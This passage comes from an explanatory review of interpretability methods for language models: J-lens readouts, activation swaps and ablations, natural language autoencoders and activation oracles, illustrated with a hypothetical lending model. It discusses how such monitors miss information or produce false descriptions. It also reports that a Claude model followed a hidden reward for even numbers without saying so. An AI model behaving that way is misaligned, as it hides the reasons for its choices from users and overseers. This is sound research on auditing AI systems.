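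GPT-2 also shows how a ranking can mislead. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in *J* makes the J-lens appear to win at 7 of the 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, this version ranks only nine different tokens first, all of them filler such as commas. A lens that lists common tokens regardless of the input can rank the next token quite well, because the next token is often common.

An independent comparison on a larger model favours the J-lens, but less clearly than Anthropic's does. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B, an open model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They presented a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways, one of which was to slip it into a question about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France". The model answered as if the falsehood were true in 18 of these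 25 cases, but in only one to four when the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth. In total it gave 29 wrong answers.

For each wrong answer, the researchers checked whether the correct name, such as Paris, was among the top ten words in the later middle layers. The J-lens found it in 25 of the 29 cases and the logit lens in 21. Results for other parts of the model show the same tendency:

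| Part of the model | Correct name found by J-lens | Correct name found by logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| First 35% | 14 | 12 |
| 35% to 61% | 23 | 20 |
| 61% to 94% | 25 | 21 |
| Last 6% | 17 | 15 |

The J-lens's lead of four cases is too small to be conclusive. If the lenses were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the same lens one time in eight (*p* = 0.125). In those four cases the J-lens ranked the correct name eighth or ninth and the logit lens ranked it between 17th and 21st, so a cut-off of 25 would have removed the difference. The correct name was rarely prominent anyway, and the J-lens ranked it first for only five of the wrong answers.

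Davide and Collovà also trained a probe on 64 other facts to tell true premises from false ones. In the same layers it recognised the falsehood in 14 of the 29 cases, and at its best layer in 18. But the probe had to judge whether each premise was false, whereas the lenses got credit for listing a name that the researchers already knew to be correct. The probe also wrongly flagged 5 of 20 true premises, or 4 at its best layer. The lenses have no comparable error rate because they rank words and don't classify premises. "Paris" might reach the top ten on many questions that mention France, including those where the model has noticed nothing wrong. Until someone counts those cases, the lenses' 25 out of 29 is weak evidence that the model recognised the falsehood.

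### The right subject but not the answer

A readout may also show what a model is working on without showing its conclusion. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, studied two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as they found their way through small mazes. At each point in the model's reasoning, they added up the probability that the J-lens gave to words about direction. They call the logarithm of this total loudness:

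loudness = log(sum of J-lens probabilities for all words on the list)

A linear probe trained at random positions in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning predicted the next move with 75% accuracy at loud positions, compared with 66% at random ones. Accuracy still rose with loudness after the researchers removed every written direction word and its neighbours, so the J-lens was detecting more than written words such as "left". The loudness of words about the maze's layout did not predict the probe's accuracy, which suggests that the effect depends on what the words are about.

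The J-lens did much worse when the researchers used it to predict the next move. They took whichever of "up", "down", "left" and "right" it ranked highest. This was correct 27% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 33% for Qwen, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe could extract the next move from the states, so the information was there, but it was not in the ranking of the four words.

For the lender, a readout full of place names would show where in the computation to look for the postcode, but might not show whether the applicant lives in the North or the South.

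### Where the signal comes from

*J* averages over all pairs of positions in a text, but some pairs contribute far more than others. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the strength of each pair in Qwen3-8B by summing the squared entries of the pair's Jacobian. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of the strongest pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, where the state mainly prepares the next token. Others involved a few positions that affected many later ones or drew on many earlier ones.

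The findings of Yan and colleagues suggest that a J-lens readout mostly describes what the model is about to say, together with content from a few influential positions, even though the formula gives equal weight to every later position. They also found that the weak pairs add noise. When they built *J* from only the strongest 20% of pairs, the intermediate word reached the top ten in an average of 22.1 places in a prompt's readouts, up from 18.7. With only the strongest 1%, the average fell to 16.5.

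Their analysis also offers a reason for the noise in early layers. Suppose that *h* follows a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, and that *f* is the average of the later last-layer states, treated as a function of *h*. A result known as Stein's lemma then gives:

average Jacobian of *f* = Cov(*f*, *h*) Cov(*h*)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the matrix from an ordinary least-squares regression of *f* on *h*. Under this assumption, the J-lens therefore gives the best linear forecast of the model's future states. Real states don't follow a normal distribution, and the layers in between are not linear. Yan and colleagues found that both sources of error grow with the distance to the last layer, so the forecast is worst in the earliest layers.

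That explanation implies that early layers could hold readable content that the J-lens misses. The Anthropic team considers this possible, but says early layers may also contain nothing that the model could put into words. In the first third of Minerva-7B, the J-lens found six correct names that the logit lens missed, and the logit lens found four that the J-lens missed. This difference looks more like chance than an advantage for either lens.

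### Long words, ambiguous words and unspoken facts

Each J-lens vector belongs to one token, so the J-lens has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. It shows "blackmail" only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A reader has to guess the rest, and "black" could also suggest a colour or a person's race. In tests with intermediate words of one to four tokens, the J-lens became much less reliable as the number of tokens increased. The Minerva comparison avoided this problem by using only facts with single-token answers, so it was an easier test than ordinary use.

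The Anthropic team tried to fill the gap with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led up to it without using it. The team then averaged the model's states at the end of the passages and adjusted the average to emphasize what distinguished that word from the others. The template lens was about equally reliable for short and long words, but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and a few irrelevant words kept appearing at the top. It also needs a vocabulary chosen in advance, so it loses part of the advantage over probes.

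A single token can also have several meanings. The unembedding has one row for "bug", whether the bug is an insect or a software fault. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) breaks the rows of the unembedding into features that many tokens share. When Qwen3.5-2B processed a sentence about a programmer who had reproduced a crash, the logit lens scored "bug" 20.4 points above "insect", and the features that contributed most to this gap concerned software defects. Using eight features for each meaning, the method identified the intended sense of 20 ambiguous words with 90% accuracy, compared with 41% when trained on shuffled labels. The model's internal state therefore distinguished the meanings, but a list of tokens would not have shown which one was active.

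The model uses some information that doesn't appear in J-lens readouts. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke each line at about the right place, which requires some record of the line's length, but no numbers appeared in the readouts. When the team asked how long a line was, number words appeared at 20 positions in the same passage. Claude also continued a sentence with an adjective where the grammar called for one, but the word "adjective" appeared only when the question was about parts of speech. A word's absence from a readout is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using the information.

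The presence of a word also doesn't show that the model has reached a conclusion about it. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it into the readout almost as often as telling Claude to concentrate on it, and telling Claude not to think about it hardly kept it out. If a model reads a compliance manual that warns against fraud, "fraud" might appear in its readouts even if the model is not planning to commit any.

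A word in the readout may also stand for a whole category. After Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, its readout contained "whale", "fish" and "submarine". The model was probably representing something more like "sea creatures" than a whale in particular. After it had read eight animals, the readout included many others that had not yet appeared in the list.

### Who chooses the text and the words

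The collection of texts used to fit a J-lens affects what the lens reads. He et al. fitted one J-lens on English text and another on Chinese text for Ministral-3-8B, then applied both to the same internal states. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt. Lenses fitted on different samples of the same language differed at that layer for at most 10% of prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, English and German lenses differed for up to 87% of prompts.

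Much of this disagreement was about language, not meaning. When the team compared the features behind the top tokens, the English and German lenses had the same leading feature for 81% of prompts at one layer, and the English and Chinese lenses did for up to 78%. For the remaining prompts, about a fifth, the lenses may also differ in meaning.

This weakens one interpretation in Anthropic's paper. When Claude was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it answered in Chinese, but the readouts at the middle layers included the English words "big" and "bigger". The researchers took this as a sign that the model in some sense "thinks in English". However, a lens fitted mainly on English text might produce English words whatever language the model works in, so the readout alone isn't enough to establish this. The researchers tried other selections of text and saw no meaningful improvement,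 but they don't report a comparison between languages.

People also choose which words to count. Dimofte and colleagues started with a handful of words about direction and used software to add words with similar spellings or meanings. After removing some obvious mistakes, they had 446 tokens for one model and 643 for the other, though they acknowledge that both lists still contained many false positives. Dropping a random fifth of the words never changed which layer they chose. An auditor searching for signs of deception would find this harder, because words such as "fake", "hidden" and "trick" have many innocent uses.

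The amount of output makes this worse. Listing ten words per token at each of 25 layers produces 250,000 entries for a 1,000-token document. If a suspicious word turned up by accident once in 50,000 entries, an auditor would find about five in every such document. One safeguard is to choose the list of suspicious words before looking and to count the same words in comparable texts where nothing is wrong.

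Even a correct and unambiguous list doesn't show how its words are related. The Anthropic team gives the example of a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight", which shows that the three concepts are present but not how the model connects them. Similarly, a readout of "income", "postcode" and "decline" from the lender's model would be the same whether the model declined the applicant because of the postcode or represented the postcode but based its decision on income alone.

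## Changing an internal state to see whether the decision changes

An auditor who finds "postcode" in a readout from the lender's model can test whether it affected the decision. The auditor changes the part of the internal state that represents postcode, then lets the model finish its computation. If the decision changes in the expected way, the model was probably using that part of the state.

When a fact is on the application form, changing the form is simpler. Editing the internal state is more useful for something the model inferred, such as a guess about the applicant's nationality, because the form has no entry to change.

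### Four kinds of edit

Most experiments use one of these edits:

1. Patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another, for example from a run about an ant into a run about a spider.
2. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the state: *h*′ = *h* + α*v*.
3. Ablation removes the part of the state that lies along a direction, using the same subtraction as amnesic probing.
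4. A J-lens swap exchanges the amounts of two words in the state and leaves everything else as it was.

For a swap, let *V* be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of the old word and the new word. Let *c* hold the amounts of these two vectors that together come closest to the state *h*. (In matrix notation, *c* = *V*⁺*h*, where *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*.) If σ(*c*) is the same pair of amounts in reverse order, then:

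*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

Suppose a state has only two numbers, the vector for "spider" is (1, 0) and the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8). The state (3.6, 0.8) is 3 times the spider vector plus 1 times the ant vector, so *c* = (3, 1) and σ(*c*) = (1, 3). The difference is (−2, 2). Multiplying by *V* gives −2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 1.6), and adding this to the original state gives (2.8, 2.4). The other edits change the same state differently:

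| Edit | New state | Amount of "spider" | Amount of "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.6, 0.8) | 3 | 1 |
| Patching in the state (1.8, 2.4) from a text about ants | (1.8, 2.4) | 0 | 3 |
| Steering towards "ant" with α = 2 | (4.8, 2.4) | 3 | 3 |
| Ablating "spider" | (0, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 |
| Swapping "spider" and "ant" | (2.8, 2.4) | 1 | 3 |

Patching replaces everything in the state, so a changed answer shows that something in it mattered but not which part. Steering can change an answer even if the model wasn't using that direction before. A swap is a more specific test because researchers can predict the new answer, and an edit that merely disrupted the model would rarely produce that answer.

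### From spider to ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens readouts of the middle layers. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every word position changed its top answer to 6.

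The team repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These swaps might have worked without any intermediate reasoning. If the vector for "spider" contained a little of "8", replacing it with "ant" could have pushed the model straight towards "6". To check, the team also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate word worked at earlier layers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer at that point.

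The calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 gave more direct evidence. Its intermediate steps are 21 and 42. When the team replaced 21 with 63 inside Sonnet 4.5, the top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they replaced 42 with 63, the top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. The same number led to different answers because the model applied whichever steps remained.

The team then asked whether J-space is special or whether any direction that encodes "spider" would work as well. They built a separate vector for each intermediate concept by averaging the model's states over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average for all the concepts. They split this vector into a J-space part, which typically accounted for 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 two-step questions, they found:

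| What the team swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the separate vectors | 61% |
| Remainder of the separate vectors | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

The last row explains much of the 28%. Changing the remainder can cause later layers to write the new concept into J-space, and holding the J-space part fixed prevents this. For these questions, a small part of the internal state had most of the effect. But the questions suited the J-lens because they all needed an intermediate concept with a one-word name.

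In another experiment, the team applied the same swap, such as "France" for "China", to several questions about a country, including its capital, language and continent, and did the same for months, animals and numbers. Overall, 76 of 192 swaps produced the answer for the new word, but success varied widely by subject, from 42 of 48 for countries to 0 of 48 for numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the J-lens readout. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the vectors for number words.

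### Readable but unused

A word can appear in a readout without affecting the task. The Anthropic team gave Claude four kinds of task on passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all four. The team then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's internal state at the positions of the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
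|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first two kinds of task on nearly every trial and had little effect on the other two. The Spanish text was still in the prompt, so the model could use it directly to continue the passage. When naming the language, the model answered "French" even though it had the same text. A monitor with access only to the word "Spanish" in the readout could not have distinguished these cases.

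Ablating a word can also affect how well Claude follows one instruction but not the opposite one. The team wrote sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implies France. Ablating "France" in the early J-space layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name the country. But when Claude was told to name a country the sentence did not describe, the same ablation made it about five times as likely to fail. An equally large edit that ablated a different word from the same category had a much smaller effect.

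Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found a similar difference between two positions in one prompt. They used MicroLens, a tool for reading and editing internal states, on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers. The model was asked to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The J-lens finds "Texas" both at "Dallas" and at the last word, "is". They tested both positions on questions about U.S. cities and similar questions about cities in other countries.

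| Test | At the city's name | At the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Median layer at which the J-lens first finds the U.S. state | 7 | 23 |
| Swapping it gives the new capital: U.S. cities | 92% | at most 8% |
| Swapping the country gives the new capital: other cities | 98% | at most 22% |
| Layers at which patching the whole internal state changes the answer: U.S. cities | up to 24 | from 25 |

Swapping "Texas" for "California" in the model's internal state at the word "Dallas" changed the answer to Sacramento. Swapping the city's name, such as "Dallas" for "Oakland", worked less often, in 65% of cases for U.S. cities and 85% for others. This suggests that when processing later words, the model mainly used the U.S. state or country it had already worked out. Random edits of the same size never worked.

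The evidence that the model doesn't use "Texas" at the last word is weaker, because the swap there made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento". The edit may have made "California" so likely that it hid any effect on the choice of capital.

Zahedi and colleagues also looked for final answers that were readable before the model had written any reasoning. Among questions the model answered correctly, the J-lens ranked the answer first at some point in the prompt for 92% of simple factual questions, 63% of questions with several steps in a row, 43% of questions that combined two facts, and 5% of puzzles about putting objects in order. They made no edits in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether the model used these early answers or worked them out again in its written steps.

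### Used but not readable

A model can also use information that the J-lens doesn't show. For example, no numbers appeared in the readouts when Claude broke lines at a fixed width. When asked how long a line was, Claude answered 46, and swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties in its internal state changed the answer to 65. The same swap changed the answer from F to S when Claude was asked only for the number's first letter, but it did not move the line breaks.

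This last result is weaker evidence than the correct line breaks, because a swap does almost nothing when neither word is present.

The sum in the earlier example shows the same problem. Replacing 21 or 42 changed Claude's answer, but swapping out the J-lens vectors for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, even though the model can't calculate 4 + 17 without using both numbers. An auditor who relied on the swap alone would have concluded that 4 and 17 didn't matter.

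Patching can detect information that a J-lens swap misses. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma words to translate into French or replace with their opposites. Patching in the whole state of a different word changed the answer to fit that word in 88% of the translations and 80% of the opposites, so the state held information that the model used. J-lens swaps succeeded at most 1% of the time. In an early layer, the J-lens ranked these words only about 200th at their own positions, and it did worse on words with many meanings. Zahedi and colleagues suggest this is because the J-lens averages over many texts and so loses effects that depend on which meaning a word has.

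To find out which abilities depend on J-space, the Anthropic team ablated the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Even when the ablation covered the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well as before at answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging the tone of a text and finding an answer in a passage, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. The ablated model was worse at translation, summaries and sonnets than the smaller Haiku 4.5 without ablation. Ablation hurt its performance on school mathematics problems much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, which supports the idea that written reasoning can serve as working memory.

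This matters for the lender because deciding on an application may be more like judging the tone of a text than answering a two-step question. If so, the postcode could affect the decision without passing through J-space, and swapping the word "postcode" would not reveal that effect.

### An outside review and two replications

Anthropic invited outside experts to review the J-lens work and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and posted his response separately as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. He, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, and repeated some of the experiments.

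| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind when told to | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Recognising misspelt words | Replicated |
| Finding an associated concept | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Swapping the intermediate step in two-step questions | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
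| Planning rhymes | Did not replicate |
| Intermediate steps in arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda thinks the two failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being weaker than Claude. The result for two-step questions is more important because it leaves open another explanation of the swaps. Suppose the direction for "Paris" is roughly a "French" direction plus a "capital city" direction, and "Beijing" is roughly "Chinese" plus "capital city". Replacing "France" with "China" would then turn Paris into Beijing by simple addition, without the model first identifying a country and looking up its capital.

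Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude, where swapping the intermediate word worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris that are related in this simple way. The Qwen result shows that to establish a two-step process, a tester has to swap the answer as well as the intermediate word and compare the results.

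*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) repeated the swaps on three models. On a Qwen model, 52% of the two-step swaps succeeded, close to Anthropic's lowest figure of 54%. Swaps across several questions about the same subject succeeded 42% of the time, compared with Anthropic's 40%. On the other two models, only 29% and 6% of the two-step swaps succeeded. Yet when these two models only had to name an item, the swap put the new item among their top five answers in 80% and 98% of cases. A swap that works well on one model or task may fail on another.

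In the invited commentary, Nanda accepts the main scientific claim, that models keep some intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the J-lens can partly read. He considers the J-lens "clearly useful as a hypothesis generation tool" but less useful for confirming hypotheses. He expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and he would like data on how often it does. He would run it early in an investigation and treat a suspicious word as some evidence, but not proof.

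He also expects errors in the J-lens vectors to matter more for edits than for readouts. A slightly wrong vector may still put the right word near the top of a list, but ablating with it removes only part of the concept, and steering with it also adds the error to the state. In a long reply, removing a concept may simply stop the model from writing the word, and the missing word then changes the rest of the text even if the concept played no part in the model's reasoning.

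### When an edit damages the model

An edit can produce an internal state that the model would never reach on its own. In the two-number example, a swap at double strength would give −1 times the spider vector plus 5 times the ant vector. Doubling the strength in the Anthropic experiment raised the number of successful swaps from 76 to 101 of 192, but a stronger edit is weaker evidence of how the model normally works.

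Nanda's team found that a group of Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's readouts after ambiguous sentences. Qwen normally recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but when the team steered its states away from these tokens, it praised the egg's nutritional value instead. Qwen may therefore use the tokens to work out ambiguous meanings. However, ablating them had little effect, and steering at only one position didn't work. The review calls the steering results decent evidence, but cautions that it is always hard to rule out that steering is just breaking the model.

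Comparing an edit with a random one of the same size helps rule out general damage as the cause of a changed answer. The size of the edit also matters, because a large enough edit can change many answers. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measured the smallest edit that changed an answer. They found the word that most often ranked first in the J-lens readouts just before the answer, then steered the state towards and away from that word in steps of 1% of the state's length.

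Wrong answers were easier to change. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions, the average push needed was 12.7% for correct answers and 4.3% for wrong ones. Across three models and five sets of questions, the size of the push was a weak to moderate signal of wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.75. The size may partly measure how close the model was to choosing another answer, since Komanduri and colleagues edited the last ten layers, where J-lens vectors begin to resemble the directions that directly control the output.

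### When the model has another route

As with erasing a probe's direction, an edit may leave the answer unchanged because the model holds a second copy of the information. Later layers may also recompute the original concept. This is why Komanduri and colleagues steered ten layers at once, and why the Anthropic team made many of its swaps at every word position. Even then, an edit along J-lens vectors does not change any copy that the model stores in another form.

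Editing at the wrong layer can be just as misleading. In the Dallas example, changing the state at the city's name had an effect only until the needed information had passed to the later words. A tester who edited that state only at layer 28 would have seen no effect and might have concluded that the model never used it. Zahedi and colleagues found where the effect stopped by patching one layer at a time. A convincing negative result therefore needs edits at many layers and positions, and evidence that the same kind of edit works on a concept the model is known to use.

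### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even perfect results from interventions may not identify a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on simple logical rules such as "exclusive or", which gives Yes when exactly one of two inputs is Yes. The networks were small enough for the researchers to search every possible part, which nobody can do with a large language model.

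Suppose the lender's model refers an application to a person when exactly one of two documents is present. It could check whether at least one document is present and then rule out the case where both are. Or it could look separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". Both methods give the same decision in all four possible cases:

| First document | Second document | At least one, but not both | One without the other | Decision |
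|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | don't refer |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | refer |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | refer |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | don't refer |

Interventions can fail to settle which of two methods a network uses, even when the methods have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues changed a step in a proposed method, changed the matching neurons in the network, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. In one network that computed "exclusive or", two different methods passed this test perfectly, each in several places in the network. The researchers also found many separate parts of the network that could each reproduce its behaviour in full, and several valid interpretations of the same part.

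These networks are far simpler than a language model, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. But researchers studying a large model usually propose one explanation and test it, and they can't tell from a good score whether a different explanation would have scored just as well.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses, including accepting any explanation that lets people predict or control the model, setting stricter criteria, and requiring several independent kinds of evidence. The right choice depends on what the explanation is for. In the lending example, the decision depends on both documents under either method, and changing the application can confirm this. That may be enough for an applicant who wants to know which factors counted. An engineer who plans to modify the model needs to know which steps it uses, because a change that is harmless under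 one method could break the other.

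## Language models trained to describe internal states

A readout of "income", "postcode" and "decline" doesn't show how the words are related, but a sentence could. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's internal state in sentences. In principle, it could write that the lender's model is about to decline an applicant because of the postcode. But it can write this even if the state contains no such information.

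### Describing a state and rebuilding it

Nobody has a large collection of internal states with correct descriptions to train a verbaliser on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by judging a description by whether another model can rebuild the state from it. Training at Anthropic repeats these steps:

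1. The target model reads some text, and the software saves its internal state *h* at one layer.
2. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the target model, receives a prompt asking for a description. The software inserts *h* into the prompt where the vector for one token would normally go.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that ends at the layer *h* came from, reads the description and produces a rebuilt state *r*.
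4. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring *r* closer to *h*.

The error is the squared distance between the two states, averaged over many examples. The score compares it with the error from always guessing the average state *m*:

score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *r*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²)

Perfect rebuilding scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

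Plain copies of the target model were a poor starting point because the verbaliser had never been given a middle-layer state in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a model would be attending to at the end of each one. Training on these guesses brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4 before any rewards were used. The descriptions begin as imitations of Claude's guesses about the text, and the rewards then favour descriptions that help the reconstructor.

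### Why accurate rebuilding doesn't require the truth

The lender's four applicants have states (52, 1), (41, 0), (24, 1) and (19, 0). If the verbaliser gives every income exactly but never mentions the postcode, the reconstructor always fills in the average postcode, 0.5. The average squared error is then 0.25, compared with 174.75 for guessing the average state, so the score is 0.999. The score is almost perfect because incomes vary much more than postcodes, even though the description omits the one fact the auditor wanted.

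A false description can score as well as a true one. If the verbaliser labels everyone who earns 52,000 a dentist and everyone who earns 19,000 a student, the reconstructor can learn to turn "dentist" into 52 and "student" into 19, even if no applicant is a dentist or a student.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 forum post, reports an experiment on this problem with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters asked Claude to make its starting guesses false. After full training, the resulting autoencoder scored 0.68, almost as high as an ordinary one, which scored 0.70. But Claude Opus 4.8 checked the autoencoder's claims against the text and rated only 0.7% of them true. The figure for the ordinary autoencoder was 7.6%, down from 21% before the rewards began, so training had improved the rebuilding but made the descriptions less accurate.

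The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that word scored 0.67, so much of the score may come from that word alone. The rewards also removed some kinds of nonsense. When the experimenters added a call to destroy Carthage to every starting guess, it disappeared within 100 training steps. Repeating the same sentence for every state doesn't help the reconstructor tell states apart, but a false statement that varies with the state can. These experiments used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents, so error rates on larger models may be lower.

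### What the descriptions get right

The same post quotes Anthropic's figures for its Claude Opus 4.6 autoencoder, which are better but still low. Claims about a text's theme were true 64% of the time, claims about named people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text did not mention. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the verbaliser invented the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" for a couplet about a carrot.

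False claims were about as common at the end of training as at the start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to test individual claims. These findings all concern claims about the text, which readers can check against the original. They can't check claims about what the model is planning this way, and there is no reason to assume that those claims are more reliable.

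The team also ran five evaluations of whether the descriptions contained information that the states were expected to hold. Results improved during training for all three Claude models tested, though sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's score on a classification task rose from 83% to 86%. The team acknowledges that a model given the original text would probably have done well on all five. The evaluations therefore show that training made the descriptions more informative, but not that the descriptions revealed anything a reader of the text would have missed.

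Another check was for hidden codes in the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the score only a little, so the reconstructor was not relying on patterns in the wording. But this test can't detect the code in the lending example, because "dentist" would still stand for 52,000 when translated into French.

The team also compared the descriptions with the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the same states, and reported strong agreement. But the features are themselves a readout of those states, so agreement with them doesn't establish that a description is true. The features were also broader than many of the verbaliser's claims, so a feature for "Korean history" would support a description that named the wrong king.

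Interventions give better evidence. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete the carrot couplet, the description gave "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two rebuilt states to the model's own state, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. However, the edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely.

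A second edit avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model with the difference between the two versions made odd answers much more common. Steering with a random direction had less effect. The edit did not introduce any number, so the description probably captured something the model used to choose. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

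### Asking questions about a state

An autoencoder's user has to wait for the relevant fact to turn up in a description. An activation oracle lets the user ask for it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of four language models to answer questions about internal states. The prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens, one for each state. After the second layer, the software adds each state *v* to the oracle's own state *h* at a placeholder, scaled to the same length:

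*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a state *v* of (0, 2) becomes (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). This scaling lets the oracle accept states from different layers, or the difference between the states of two models.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a system prompt, such as what tone it told the assistant to take
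- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the tokens whose states the oracle received

In each case, the correct answer comes from the text that the target model read or wrote. An oracle can therefore get a perfect score by working out roughly what the text was, without learning anything about how the target model used it. Training also did not teach the oracle to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often answers when it has little basis for doing so.

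A question can lead an oracle to invent an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles, and found that simple rewording changed their scores by up to 10% in either direction. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a motive to do with making brand names memorable. An auditor who asks whether a model is being deceptive suggests an answer, so an unprompted description that mentions deception is somewhat stronger evidence.

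In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make oracles more reliable. They wrote new training questions about the later part of a chain of thought, choosing ones that would be hard to answer from the earlier text but might be answerable from the model's states. This improved the oracles more than any other change in their recipe, although they say the oracles still frequently invent details.

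They also tested repeated sampling, asking an oracle ten times for a secret word and keeping the answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% without the filter to 94.3% among the answers that passed it, but only 19.4% of cases passed, so an auditor would get no answer in the other 80.6%. The filter also can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time.

### Reading the state or guessing from the text?

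In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether descriptions add anything to the input by giving a model the original text instead of the internal states. They used questions from earlier research on verbalisers, such as which currency a country uses. A verbaliser trained to answer questions, an earlier version of the activation oracle, averaged 64% correct on a Llama model and 61% on a Ministral model. The same models scored 64% and 68% with only the text. High scores on these questions therefore can't show that a verbaliser reads anything from the internal states except the text.

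The team then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the states. When another model answered from this imperfect reconstruction, it matched the verbaliser on most of the question sets. This shows that the states hold enough of the text for the verbaliser to work in the same way, but it doesn't prove that it does.

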